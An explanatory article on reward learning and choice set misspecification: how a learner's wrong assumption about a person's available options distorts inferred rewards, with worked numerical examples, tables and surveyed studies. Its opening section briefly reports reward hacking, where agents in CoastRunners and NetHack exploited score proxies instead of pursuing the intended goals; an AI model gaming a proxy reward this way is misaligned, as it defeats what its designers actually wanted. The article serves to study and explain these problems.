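# Choice set misspecification: inferring rewards when the learner is wrong about the options a person had

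## How a reward is inferred from a choice, and where the set of options enters

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, infers what a person wants from what the person does. The person may steer a robot arm, pick the better of two video clips, or hit an off switch. The learner then searches for a reward function that makes sense of this behaviour, where a reward function is a rule that assigns a number to every possible course of events. Because a choice is informative only relative to the alternatives, the learner also needs the set of options the person was choosing from. It usually has to assume this set, and choice set misspecification is the error of assuming the wrong one.

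### Why learn a reward from people

The obvious alternative is to write the reward function by hand, which works for some tasks. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the example of chess, where the reward can be fully specified as 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for everything else. Most tasks are harder to specify, so designers usually reward something measurable that tends to go along with what they want. A strong optimiser then finds ways to increase the measured quantity without producing what they want.

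*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of this. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers rewarded an agent with the game's score, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats, and scored about 20 percent higher than human players. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, although the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back up.

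A designer can also leave something out of a reward function because it never came up in testing. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests it on grass and dirt. When deployed, the robot encounters lava, to which her reward function assigns an arbitrary value, and it may well drive in. They propose that the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the environments where she tested it. Those environments contained no lava, so the robot can't infer anything about her preferences from the fact that she left lava out.

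If a written reward function is evidence of what a person wants, so is nearly everything else the person does. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan describes the reward function as something in the person's head that the machine can't observe directly. The machine observes the person's behaviour, and to infer the reward from it, the machine needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward. Learning from people's choices in this way now helps steer commercial AI products. Van Roy thinks it often works better than writing rewards by hand but remains open to the same kind of exploitation.

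### The framework: options, groundings and noisy choice

The evidence comes in different forms, and for years each form had its own algorithm. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one description covers most of them. The learner treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options and assumes that the chosen option has a high reward, or at least a fairly high one. Robotics researchers still use this framework, called reward-rational implicit choice. For example, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use it to analyze four kinds of feedback in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*.

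A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's complete path across a room. The reward function $r$ assigns a number to each trajectory. The person chooses an option $c^*$ from a choice set $C$. Often the option is something other than a trajectory, such as a sentence, a shove or the press of a button, so $r$ doesn't apply to it directly. A grounding function $\psi$ therefore maps each option to the trajectory it stands for, or to a probability distribution over several trajectories.

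The last ingredient is a model of how well people choose. Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

When an option stands for several possible trajectories, the formula uses their expected reward in place of $r$. When the rationality parameter $\beta$ is zero, the person picks at random, and as it grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. With two options, the formula reduces to the logistic curve that Van Roy gives for choices between pairs of trajectories.

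Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If a person falls short of the best available reward by an amount $\epsilon$ on average, many patterns of choice could produce that shortfall. The Boltzmann formula has the highest entropy of these, so using it adds no further assumption about how the person goes wrong. Each $\epsilon$ corresponds to exactly one $\beta$. The formula is still a poor description of real people. In *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan herself calls the model completely wrong, though useful.

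Given a choice, the learner updates its belief with Bayes' rule. Each candidate reward function starts with a prior probability $P(r)$, and the learner multiplies this by how probable the observed choice would be if that candidate were true:

$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

If $\beta$ goes to infinity, the person never errs and the probabilities drop out. What remains is a list of inequalities, one for each option in the set:

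$$r(\psi(c^*)) \ge r(\psi(c)) \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

The learner keeps the reward functions that satisfy all of the inequalities and discards the rest. If rewards are weighted sums of features (such as distance travelled or time spent on grass), each inequality is a flat cut through the space of possible weights, and the true weights must lie on one side of it. Larian and colleagues use this limit to compare kinds of feedback by how small a region of weights each one leaves.

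### Five kinds of feedback

| Feedback | Options the learner assumes | What each option stands for | Does the person see the options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself | Yes |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself | No |
| Physical correction | Every displacement of the robot the person could have made | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position | No |
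| Switching off | Press the switch, or do nothing | Pressing: the path so far, then standing still to the end. Doing nothing: the planned path | No |
| Hand-written (proxy) reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The paths the robot takes in the training environment when it optimises that function | No |

The last column matters most for choice set misspecification. In a comparison the set is explicit, because someone shows the person two trajectories and the learner has a record of both. In the other four rows the set is implicit, so the learner sees what the person did and has to assume what else they could have done. Jeon and colleagues present this as a tradeoff. An implicit set lets the learner consider far more alternatives than anyone could show a person, such as every path a robot arm might take, but they call it "risky" because the learner may get the set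 wrong and infer a worse reward as a result. In their closing remarks they add that a learner with a wrong model of the person can end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

A small grid world that the same authors use as an illustration shows how much of the information comes from the unchosen options. A robot has to cross a room with a rug in it, and the candidate rewards differ in how they weigh staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal square. In the comparison, both paths end at the goal, so the learner finds out about the rug but nothing about the goal. A correction reveals nothing about the goal either, because every corrected path ends there. In the demonstration, the assumed alternatives include paths that never reach the goal, so the learner can also rule out every reward function on which reaching it is bad.

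This is also why demonstrations look so efficient. Larian and colleagues gave each kind of feedback a budget of five queries and measured the region of reward weights that remained possible. Demonstrations left the smallest region because each one adds many inequalities, while a comparison adds only one. (With unlimited feedback, comparisons identify the reward most precisely.) But the extra inequalities from a demonstration are justified only if the person could have done the other things and chose not to.

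The same physical correction can be interpreted as a choice from different sets of options, and the correction itself does not show which set is right. Robot controllers traditionally treated a human shove as a disturbance to resist, but Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat it as an observation about the person's objective. Jeon and colleagues take the options to be all the displacements the person could have applied, while Larian and colleagues use only two, the corrected path and the original one. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) notes that earlier correction methods assume the person responds by displacing the robot, and it adds the option of moving something in the scene instead.

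*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) treats a person pressing a robot's off switch as evidence about the true objective, in a game where the robot has a single action to take or not. Jeon and colleagues extend this to the robot's whole path, inferring that the person preferred the robot stopping where it was to carrying on. Although switching off looks like the simplest case, the two-option set is still a guess, because someone within reach of the switch could often have pushed the arm or shouted instead. This complication belongs with the question of how people group their options.

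With proxy rewards, the set of options is larger and stranger, because it consists of all the reward functions Alice might have typed. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists this set among the things the learner knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also take it as given, but an exact calculation would mean solving a planning problem for every function in the set. They therefore replace it with either a finite sample of reward functions or the trajectories possible in the training environment. Either way, the computation uses a set of options that doesn't exactly match the definition.

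### What the denominator does

In the Boltzmann formula, the numerator depends only on the option the person chose. The choice set appears in one place, the sum underneath. To see what it does there, compare two candidate reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, after a single choice (leaving out the grounding function to keep the line short):

$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid c^*)}{P(r_2 \mid c^*)} = \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)} \times \frac{e^{\beta r_1(c^*)}}{e^{\beta r_2(c^*)}} \times \frac{Z_2}{Z_1}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta r_i(c)}$$

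The first fraction is the prior. The second compares the reward each candidate assigns to the option the person chose. The set $C$ enters only through $Z_1$ and $Z_2$.

Without the sum, a reward function could be favored just for rating every option highly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the sum provides calibration by comparing the chosen option with the alternatives under the same reward function, so a candidate gains nothing by raising the reward of every trajectory.

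If the learner adds one more option, $x$, to the set, each $Z_i$ grows by $e^{\beta r_i(x)}$, and the observed choice becomes less probable under every candidate. Its probability falls by the largest factor under the candidates that rate $x$ highly compared with the rest of the set. The odds between two candidates stay the same only if $x$ makes up the same share of the sum under both. This update is correct if the person saw $x$ and turned it down, but the formula treats every option in the set as rejected, even one that was available in principle but that the person never saw.

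The effect is more severe in the limit of perfect choice. Each added option imposes one more inequality and rules out the reward functions that violate it. If the person never had that option, the true reward function can be among those ruled out.

Ordinary language depends on this kind of reasoning. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey it by standing still. But a person who wanted that could have said so more briefly, so the robot can infer that she wants it to go somewhere. The inference is sound as long as the shorter instruction was available to her and she had it in mind.

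An error in the assumed set of options compounds with repeated demonstrations. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) write out the learner's belief after $N$ demonstrations, and the sum over options is raised to the power $N$. The learner assumes the same set each time, so a mistake in the set enters the calculation $N$ times, and it always shifts the belief in the same direction if the person keeps making the same choice.

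### The true set and the assumed set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines this weak point. It distinguishes two sets that the framework had treated as one. The true choice set, $C_H$, contains the options the person was able to choose and did consider. The assumed choice set, $C_R$, contains the options the learner believes the person was choosing from. The person chooses according to $P(c \mid r, C_H)$, but the learner updates as though the choice came from $P(c \mid r, C_R)$. Choice set misspecification occurs whenever $C_R$ differs from $C_H$.

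$C_R$ is the set of options the learner assumes the person had. The R stands for robot, so $C_R$ can be mistaken for the set of things the robot can do. A robot arm may be able to carry a full cup perfectly level, but that path belongs in $C_R$ only if the learner assumes the person guiding the arm could have produced it. In Jonnavittula and Losey's main example, a user with a joystick wants to keep the coffee upright, but even her best attempt spills at least three quarters of it. A learner that counts the level path among her options infers that she wanted to spill the coffee, because she appears to have passed over many paths that spill less.

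The learner can detect the error if the person chooses something outside $C_R$, because it had assumed that choice was impossible. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe default behaviour. They therefore study the cases in which the chosen option lies in both sets, and sort them into five classes by how the sets overlap and where the best option is. In all five, the learner had thought the choice possible, so it doesn't notice the error, and the reward it infers may be badly wrong.

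### A shopper and two packs of peanuts

In the paper's opening example, a supermarket stocks two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheap and dull-looking but has more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The learner assumes she saw both, so it infers that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues describe the example only in words, but applying the formula to it takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses with equal prior probability, and $\beta$ is 1. If the shopper likes flashy packs, the flashy pack has a reward of 2 and the plain one a reward of 1. If she likes more peanuts, the rewards swap.

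For the learner that assumes both packs were available, the probability of buying the flashy pack under the first hypothesis is $e^2/(e^2 + e)$, which is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 0.73. Under the second, it is $e/(e + e^2)$, or 0.27. With equal priors, these are also the learner's beliefs after one purchase, so it gives "likes flashy packs" a probability of 0.73.

A learner using the true set would sum over only the flashy pack. The probability of buying it would then be $e^2/e^2 = 1$ under the first hypothesis and $e/e = 1$ under the second. The shopper would buy the only pack she sees whatever her tastes are, so the learner's belief stays at 0.5.

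The numerators, 7.39 and 2.72, are the same in both calculations. With the true set, each numerator is divided by an equal denominator, so both ratios are 1 and the belief doesn't change. With both packs in the set, the denominator is 10.11 under either hypothesis, so the belief shifts toward the hypothesis with the larger numerator.

The shopper then comes back and does the same thing again:

| Flashy packs bought | Belief in "likes flashy packs" if the learner assumes she saw both | Correct belief |
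|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

More data makes the error worse. Each purchase multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7, so after five purchases they are 148 to 1. The learner's near-certainty would be justified if the shopper had seen both packs, because a peanut lover would then buy the flashy one five times in a row with a probability of only about 0.0014. Random noise in someone's choices tends to average out over many observations, but this error does not, because the shopper overlooks the plain pack on every trip and the learner misreads every trip in the same way.

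The learner can be misled even if she overlooks the plain pack only some of the time. Suppose she does love peanuts, and chooses with $\beta = 1$ whenever she notices both packs, so that she buys the plain one on 73 percent of those trips. The learner's belief moves toward "likes flashy packs" if she buys the flashy pack on more than half of all her trips, which happens once she misses the plain pack on about 32 percent of them. Past that point, a learner with unlimited data becomes sure of the opposite of her taste, even if she still notices both packs on about two trips in three.

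Lowering $\beta$ in the learner, so that it expects noisier choices, only slows this down. In the original case, where she never sees the plain pack, the odds after $N$ purchases are $e^{\beta N}$, so with half the $\beta$ the learner needs ten purchases to reach the same odds it had reached after five.

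## Why the assumed options can be wrong, and which other errors look the same

The shopper passed over the plain pack because she didn't notice it, but an option can also be missing because the person never thought of it. Experiments on decision-making usually give people a list of options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that in everyday life people have to come up with the options themselves. A learner watching them has to guess which options they came up with.

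### How an option goes missing

Sometimes the learner assumes an option that the person can't carry out. In a simulation by Jonnavittula and Losey, three race cars drive through an obstacle course at the same time, but the user can steer only one of them at any moment. If the learner assumes she could have steered all three through without a collision, it will infer from her collisions that she doesn't much mind hitting things. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point in their essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a learner that wrongly assumes people can perform an action may infer that they place a high value on not performing it.

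Failing to notice an option is probably very common. *A Perspective on Consumers 3.0* describes a classic study in which laundry detergent shoppers examined 1.4 packages on average before choosing, and only 11 percent examined more than two. Sales records don't show which products a shopper examined, so *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* had to reconstruct wine buyers' options from transactions. If other customers bought wines Y and Z in the same store on the same day, Y and Z counted as options for the customer who bought X. If wine buyers examine as few products as the detergent shoppers did, they never considered most of those wines.

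A person may also not know about an option, or may know about it but not think of it. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* notes that when a waiter asks a guest what she would like to drink before she has seen a menu, she can order only what she recalls. If the restaurant makes a ginger beer she has never heard of, her ordering a cola is no evidence of whether she would have liked the ginger beer better.

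Finally, she may take the task to exclude the option. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* discusses vegans to whom buying animal products simply doesn't occur while they shop. A learner that counts cheese among such a shopper's options will treat every trip as a fresh verdict on the taste or price of cheese. This case is less clean than the others, because what she excludes does reflect something she values, and a learner that just strikes cheese off the list loses that information. (The simulated person in Freedman and colleagues' experiments who considers only paths ending at the goal is a simpler example.)

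### Options the learner has not thought of

The learner can also assume that people have fewer options than they do. The person may be "more versatile" than it assumes, as Freedman and colleagues put it. For example, a learner might assume that nobody can keep a coffee cup level with a joystick, when a skilled user can. If she carries the cup level, the learner observes something it had assumed was impossible. But if the coffee is stale and she tips it out on purpose, the learner may infer that this was the best she could do, because its assumed options don't include keeping the cup level.

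The person may also know of options that the learner doesn't. The wine researchers left out every wine with fewer than 1,000 recorded purchases, so their reconstruction of a customer's options would omit a rare bottle that the customer picked up and put back. Or the person may think the task allows more than the learner expects. For example, a robot may expect her to push its arm away from a laptop, but she moves the laptop instead.

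### One walk, five explanations

A learner can misread a choice for reasons other than a wrong choice set. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed people a map of a man walking to a doughnut shop even though another branch was closer to where he started, and asked them to explain his route. Some wrote that he didn't know about the closer branch, some that he might like the farther one more, and some that he had been heading for a vegetarian café and gave in to temptation on the way.

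Suppose for simplicity that there are only the two doughnut shops. The learner has a street map, a log of the man's movements, and a reward function with two features, the length of the walk and how much he likes each shop's doughnuts. It assumes that he considered both shops and that he rarely errs. It therefore concludes that he prefers the doughnuts at the farther shop. In fact he likes both equally and would rather walk less, and any of the following could have happened:

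| What happened | What the learner gets wrong |
|---|---|
| He has never heard of the nearer shop | The choice set |
| He was on the phone and missed his turning | β |
| He took a street that he thought led to the nearer shop | His belief about what actions lead to |
| A sign on the nearer shop's door said it was closed, and the log doesn't cover signs | The information he had |
| His sister works at the farther shop, and the learner has no feature for company | The list of reward hypotheses |

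Observing one walk isn't enough to tell these errors apart, and observing more may not be either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward function and the way the person turns it into behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from this result and learns the behaviour model from data. Telling the errors apart requires something more, such as watching the man do a task whose goal is already known, watching him in a changed situation, or asking him.

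**He slipped.** If he missed the turning by mistake, a learner that sets β too high concludes that he likes the farther shop's doughnuts. Under the Boltzmann formula, someone with a positive β never picks the worse of two options more than half the time, so if he only slipped, he will go to the nearer shop on most days. If he goes to the farther one on most days, slips can't explain it, but not knowing about the nearer shop can. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice identifies the best actions, given enough data, only if the person takes them most often, and a missing option breaks this condition.

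Letting the learner estimate the noise doesn't solve the problem. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last possible day. After six days, a learner that allowed for noise but not for procrastination assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she wrote it, that probability returned to roughly its starting value, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A low estimate of β can therefore mean that the person was erratic or that some other part of the learner's model is wrong.

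Repetition is also harder to interpret if the man is new in town. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring their preferences and shows that in other cases none is possible. A newcomer still learning his way around would probably shift toward the nearer shop gradually, whereas one who had never heard of it would switch on the day he discovered it.

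**He had the wrong idea of where the street led.** The learner assumes he wanted the outcome he got, so it again concludes that he prefers the farther shop. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) showed in a simulated grid world that standard methods fail to recover the reward when someone acts sensibly on false beliefs about what actions do. It proposes watching the person on tasks where the reward is known, and working out which beliefs would make the behaviour sensible. One such task isn't enough, since the learner could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person believes every action leads straight to the target. A researcher could therefore also ask the man to post a letter next door to the nearer shop. If he takes the same wrong street, he is mistaken about where it leads. If he goes straight there, a missing option becomes more likely, though he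 will probably see the shop on the way, and then the option is no longer missing.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their actions was slower than the game's real physics. When the program adjusted their actions to have the effect in the real game that they would have had under the fitted physics, the players landed more often, and their agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

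Jonnavittula and Losey used the same game to study missing options. Their simulated players know the physics but can't change their input often enough to land well. A player who can't press the buttons fast enough might look much like one who expects a slower game, so the fit to a slower game doesn't by itself show which problem Reddy and colleagues' players had. To find out, one could pause the game and ask players where the craft will be a second later. A player who answers correctly and still crashes knows the physics but lacks the option needed to land.

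Ignorance of an option and a false belief about it can be hard to separate even in principle. One participant in Evans and colleagues' experiment wrote of the walker, "He did not know there was a closer location". Their model represents this as a belief that the nearer shop has a probability below 0.15 of being open. One could just as well delete the shop from his choice set. With a reasonably high β, the two approaches make nearly the same predictions, because a shop he expects to find closed adds very little to the sum in the denominator. The predictions differ if checking takes little effort, since the walker may go and look at a shop he thinks is probably closed, but not at one he has never heard of.

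**The person saw something that isn't in the log.** *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A suits the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B suits the rest. The doctors prescribe accordingly, but the dataset omits blood pressure. A standard learner may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors are choosing badly.

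A sign of missing information is that people act differently in situations that look identical in the data. Benac and colleagues measure how much the reward must be adjusted, separately for each patient's stay, to make the doctors' decisions look optimal. In intensive-care records on low blood pressure, a standard learner using all the recorded variables matched 63 percent of the treatment decisions, and the adjusted one matched 89 percent. The adjustment had to be more than twice as large when the learner was given only the time of each decision, as expected if it stands in for missing information. However, the method assumes that the doctors choose well from a common set of treatments. If some wards had run out of a drug, their doctors would also have acted differently in identical-looking cases, and the method would count this as missing information.

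We can check the walker's case by recording what he could see. If he goes to the farther shop only on days when the sign is up, the sign explains his choice. If he had never heard of the nearer shop, he would go to the farther one whether or not the sign was up.

**He wanted something the learner has no hypothesis for.** The learner has no feature for company, so it attributes his choice to the doughnuts. It might then have a box delivered from the farther shop when he would rather have visited his sister. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues try to detect this error by estimating β together with the reward. If the person's behaviour looks like noise under every hypothesis, the learner may lack the right one.

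In one study, researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot's hypotheses covered only efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. From one starting position, β was low under every hypothesis, as it should be. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

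A β that is low everywhere doesn't prove that a hypothesis is missing, either. When the same researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the best path by the robot's formula was to drop to the tabletop at once and skim along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy to the robot even though the correct hypothesis was on its list. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right reward. Bobu and colleagues attribute the apparent noise to a feature that people find unintuitive. But dropping the arm straight down may never have occurred to them, in which case the assumed options were wrong.

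Telling the man about the nearer shop distinguishes a missing option from the sister's influence. If he starts going there, he hadn't known about it, and if he keeps walking to the farther one, he has some reason to. Observing him in a different situation, such as on his sister's day off, then narrows down the reason. The robot could also tell him what it has inferred, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where it puts a person's apparent preferences into words. If the robot said that he prefers the farther shop's doughnuts, he might answer that his sister works there, or ask what other shop there is.

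### Possible, but very laborious

The joystick user from earlier can't keep her coffee upright. Suppose instead that she could, by slowly moving the arm one joint at a time for twenty minutes, but never does. We can model this by leaving the level path out of her choice set, or by including it with a penalty for the effort. Psychologists tend to do the latter. For example, *Conquering the inner couch potato* models people as discounting a reward by the effort it takes.

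Her behaviour barely distinguishes the two. In a made-up example, a full cup is worth 4 to her, and the quick path saves a quarter of it, worth 1. Knocking the cup over is worth 0. The level path saves the whole cup, but the time and trouble subtract 7, which leaves −3. With β at 1, she takes the quick path 73 percent of the time if the level path is outside her set, and 72 percent if it is inside. In the second case, she takes the level path about once in 76 attempts.

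Now a robot has to carry the coffee by itself, with no need for a joystick. Suppose the twenty-minute wait for her coffee accounts for 4 of the 7 and the work at the controls for the other 3. A slow robot spares her only the work, while a fast one spares her the wait as well. The quick path is worth 1 whoever carries the cup.

| Description of her choice | How often she takes the quick path | Value of the level path with a fast robot | With a slow robot |
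|---|---|---|---|
| Level path outside her set | 73% | 4 | 4 |
| Inside, with the whole cost attached to the path | 72% | −3 | −3 |
| Inside, with waiting and joystick work kept apart | 72% | 4 | 0 |

If the learner assigns the whole penalty to the level path, even a fast robot will avoid that path and spill most of her coffee, although the path isn't difficult for the robot. If the learner leaves the level path out of her choice set, a fast robot does the right thing, but a slow one makes her wait twenty minutes for a full cup when she would rather have a quarter of a cup now. Only the third description leads to the right choice in both cases.

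The true choice set includes only options the person considered, so the level path belongs in it only if she thought about spending the twenty minutes and decided against it. If the path does belong, the learner should record whose effort it would take. Bobu and colleagues' model of corrections does this by adding a term for the force the person applies, separate from the features of the robot's path. The robot then learns her preferences about the path without counting her reluctance to push as one of them.

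From her ordinary behaviour, one can learn at most that the work and the wait total 7. An easier controller would help separate them by removing the work and leaving the wait. To test whether the level path is in her set, one could make the drink worth more. If it were worth three times as much, she would take the level path 88 percent of the time if the path was in her set with a penalty of 7, and never if it was outside her set. However, a person who had dismissed the level path without thinking might reconsider it once the drink was worth more.

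Steinhardt and Evans argue more generally that predicting behaviour well doesn't guarantee a correct inference about values. Their example is someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly on 99 percent of the days, while one that correctly infers the goal but gets some details wrong may score lower. Training on predictive accuracy would then favour the wrong account of her values. The mistake shows only when a shortcut to the goal appears, such as a robot that can easily do what she finds laborious, and the first learner wrongly predicts that she will carry on with the boring task.

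Steinhardt and Evans doubt that testing people in more situations would always be enough. Their essay describes Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well across a wide range of situations, but they think it may still be false. If Bob is sure he would relapse, he may not consider quitting for good as an option, and a learner that assumes he does will treat every cigarette he smokes as a choice against quitting.

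## Options that the person groups or describes differently

A learner and a person can agree on what the person can do but divide it into options differently. Someone walking around a pond may see two options, left and right, while a robot's planner lists one path on the left and three on the right. This difference can change the probabilities the Boltzmann formula assigns, because its denominator has one term for each listed option.

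### Counting one option three times

If the left path and the right path are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding two near-copies of the right path gives each of the four paths a probability of 1/4. The predicted probability of going left halves, even though the left path hasn't changed and neither new path is better.

The cause is an assumption called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. Left and right started out equally likely, so they have to stay equally likely, and each new copy has to be as likely as either of them. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, retell the classic objection, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose the population splits evenly between preferring red buses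 and blue ones, and also between preferring company A's red buses and company B's. The assumption then implies that two-thirds will take a red bus once both companies run them, although a second red bus gives people who prefer blue no reason to switch.

Exact copies do no harm if the person chooses perfectly, because a copy only repeats an inequality that the learner already has. With a finite β, though, $k$ copies of an option $x$ count as much as a single option with a higher reward:

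$$k\,e^{\beta r(x)} = e^{\beta\,(r(x) + \ln k/\beta)}$$

With three copies and a β of 1, the bonus is 1.1. A learner that lists three right-hand paths therefore overestimates how often people go right. If an indifferent walker goes left half the time, the learner infers that her reward for the left path is 1.1 higher than for the right.

The learner also draws wrong conclusions from individual walks. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. One gives the left path a reward of 1 and every right path 0, and the other does the reverse.

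| | One path on each side | Three paths on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in "prefers left" after she goes left | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Belief in "prefers right" after she goes right | 0.73 | 0.63 |

If a person goes left five times and right five times, a learner that counts one path on each side stays at a 50 percent probability that the person prefers the left. If the learner instead counts three paths on the right, it becomes 99 percent sure that the person prefers the left.

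### Dividing by the number of neighbours

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each option's weight by how many similar options surround it:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\bar\xi} s(\xi, \bar\xi)}$$

Here $s$ measures the similarity of two trajectories. It is highest when their features are identical and falls along a bell curve as their features become more different. If the three right-hand paths are nearly identical, each gets a third of its former weight, so the left path's probability returns to 1/2 and each right path's becomes 1/6.

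They tested this on people recruited online, who chose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw a left route and a right route of equal length, and 47.5 percent went left. The other group saw two more routes on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns as the original. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 percent of the second group will go left, while the similarity-weighted model predicts 47.5 percent again. The actual figure was 41 percent. (Both groups also saw a route through the obstacle as an attention test, which three of the 80 participants failed.)

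This is evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, but the second group had only 37 people, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. People might merge similar routes completely or only partly. Participants also somewhat favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

A better model of choice should also improve inferences about reward, provided that people choose that way. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, in a grid world with two objects to approach or avoid. For each kind of demonstration, the model that generated it gave the true reward a higher probability than the other model did. The Boltzmann learner inferred too little from paths that had many near-copies and too much from paths that had few.

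In one case, two of the demonstrated paths passed closer to the lower object than the others and had more near-copies. The Boltzmann learner gave those two almost no weight and assigned high probability to the explanation that the robot should avoid both objects. This was correct only by luck, because if the other paths had had more near-copies, it would have assigned equally high probability to the wrong explanation. The similarity-weighted learner's probability remained split between two explanations.

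A real robot arm's possible paths form a continuum, so the learner can only sample some of them to estimate the denominator, and the number of near-copies depends partly on how it samples. The researchers had 12 people guide an arm carrying a coffee mug, then repeated the inference with ten different samples of paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the similarity-weighted learner's conclusions varied less between samples than the Boltzmann learner's did with 10, 30 or 100 paths per sample, but not with 300. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann learner was more consistent, perhaps because a few demonstrations with hardly any near-copies dominated its conclusions every time. The experiment measured consistency and not accuracy, because nobody knew these people's true reward functions.

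The remedy also requires knowing which options seem alike to the person. In another simulation, the simulated people judged similarity partly by a path's location on the grid. The similarity-weighted learner still did better, even though it couldn't take location into account. But if people see a difference between options that look identical to the learner, dividing the weight among those options would be a mistake.

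Pairwise choices may not reveal how people group options. In Debreu's example of two red buses and a blue one, people split evenly between any two buses, whether or not they regard the red ones as interchangeable. Offering all three at once would distinguish these cases, because half of the riders would take the blue bus if the red ones are interchangeable to them, and a third would if all three are unrelated. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove more generally that, in a standard model where tastes for different options can be correlated, choices of the best of three options identify the correlations, but pairwise choices never do, however many are observed.

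### Choosing a taxi instead of a route

People also group actions into longer plans. Cundy and Filan (2018) point out in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi, not among all the routes she could physically follow. She might never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. A learner that assumes she weighs every step separately has to find a reward that explains every step.

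In one simulation, a taxi driver on a five-by-five grid knew how to get to certain cells and planned around them. He might reach a landmark, for example, by driving to his workplace next to it and then going one cell further. The learner was given the reward except for which cells, up to five of them, carried no penalty for entering. A standard learner assigned the true reward a lower probability with each trip, while one given the driver's habitual routes kept assigning it a high probability. A learner given only a rough idea of the routes he might know still assigned the true reward a probability of 0.55 after five trips, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard learner.

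The gain was smaller with real people. In the online game Wikispeedia, players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. Cundy and Filan used a program to infer which of two articles a player was trying to reach. Its accuracy rose from 62 to 66 percent when they assumed that players navigate through familiar articles such as "United States". The fit was best with about 150 such articles.

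### Near-copies among chatbot answers

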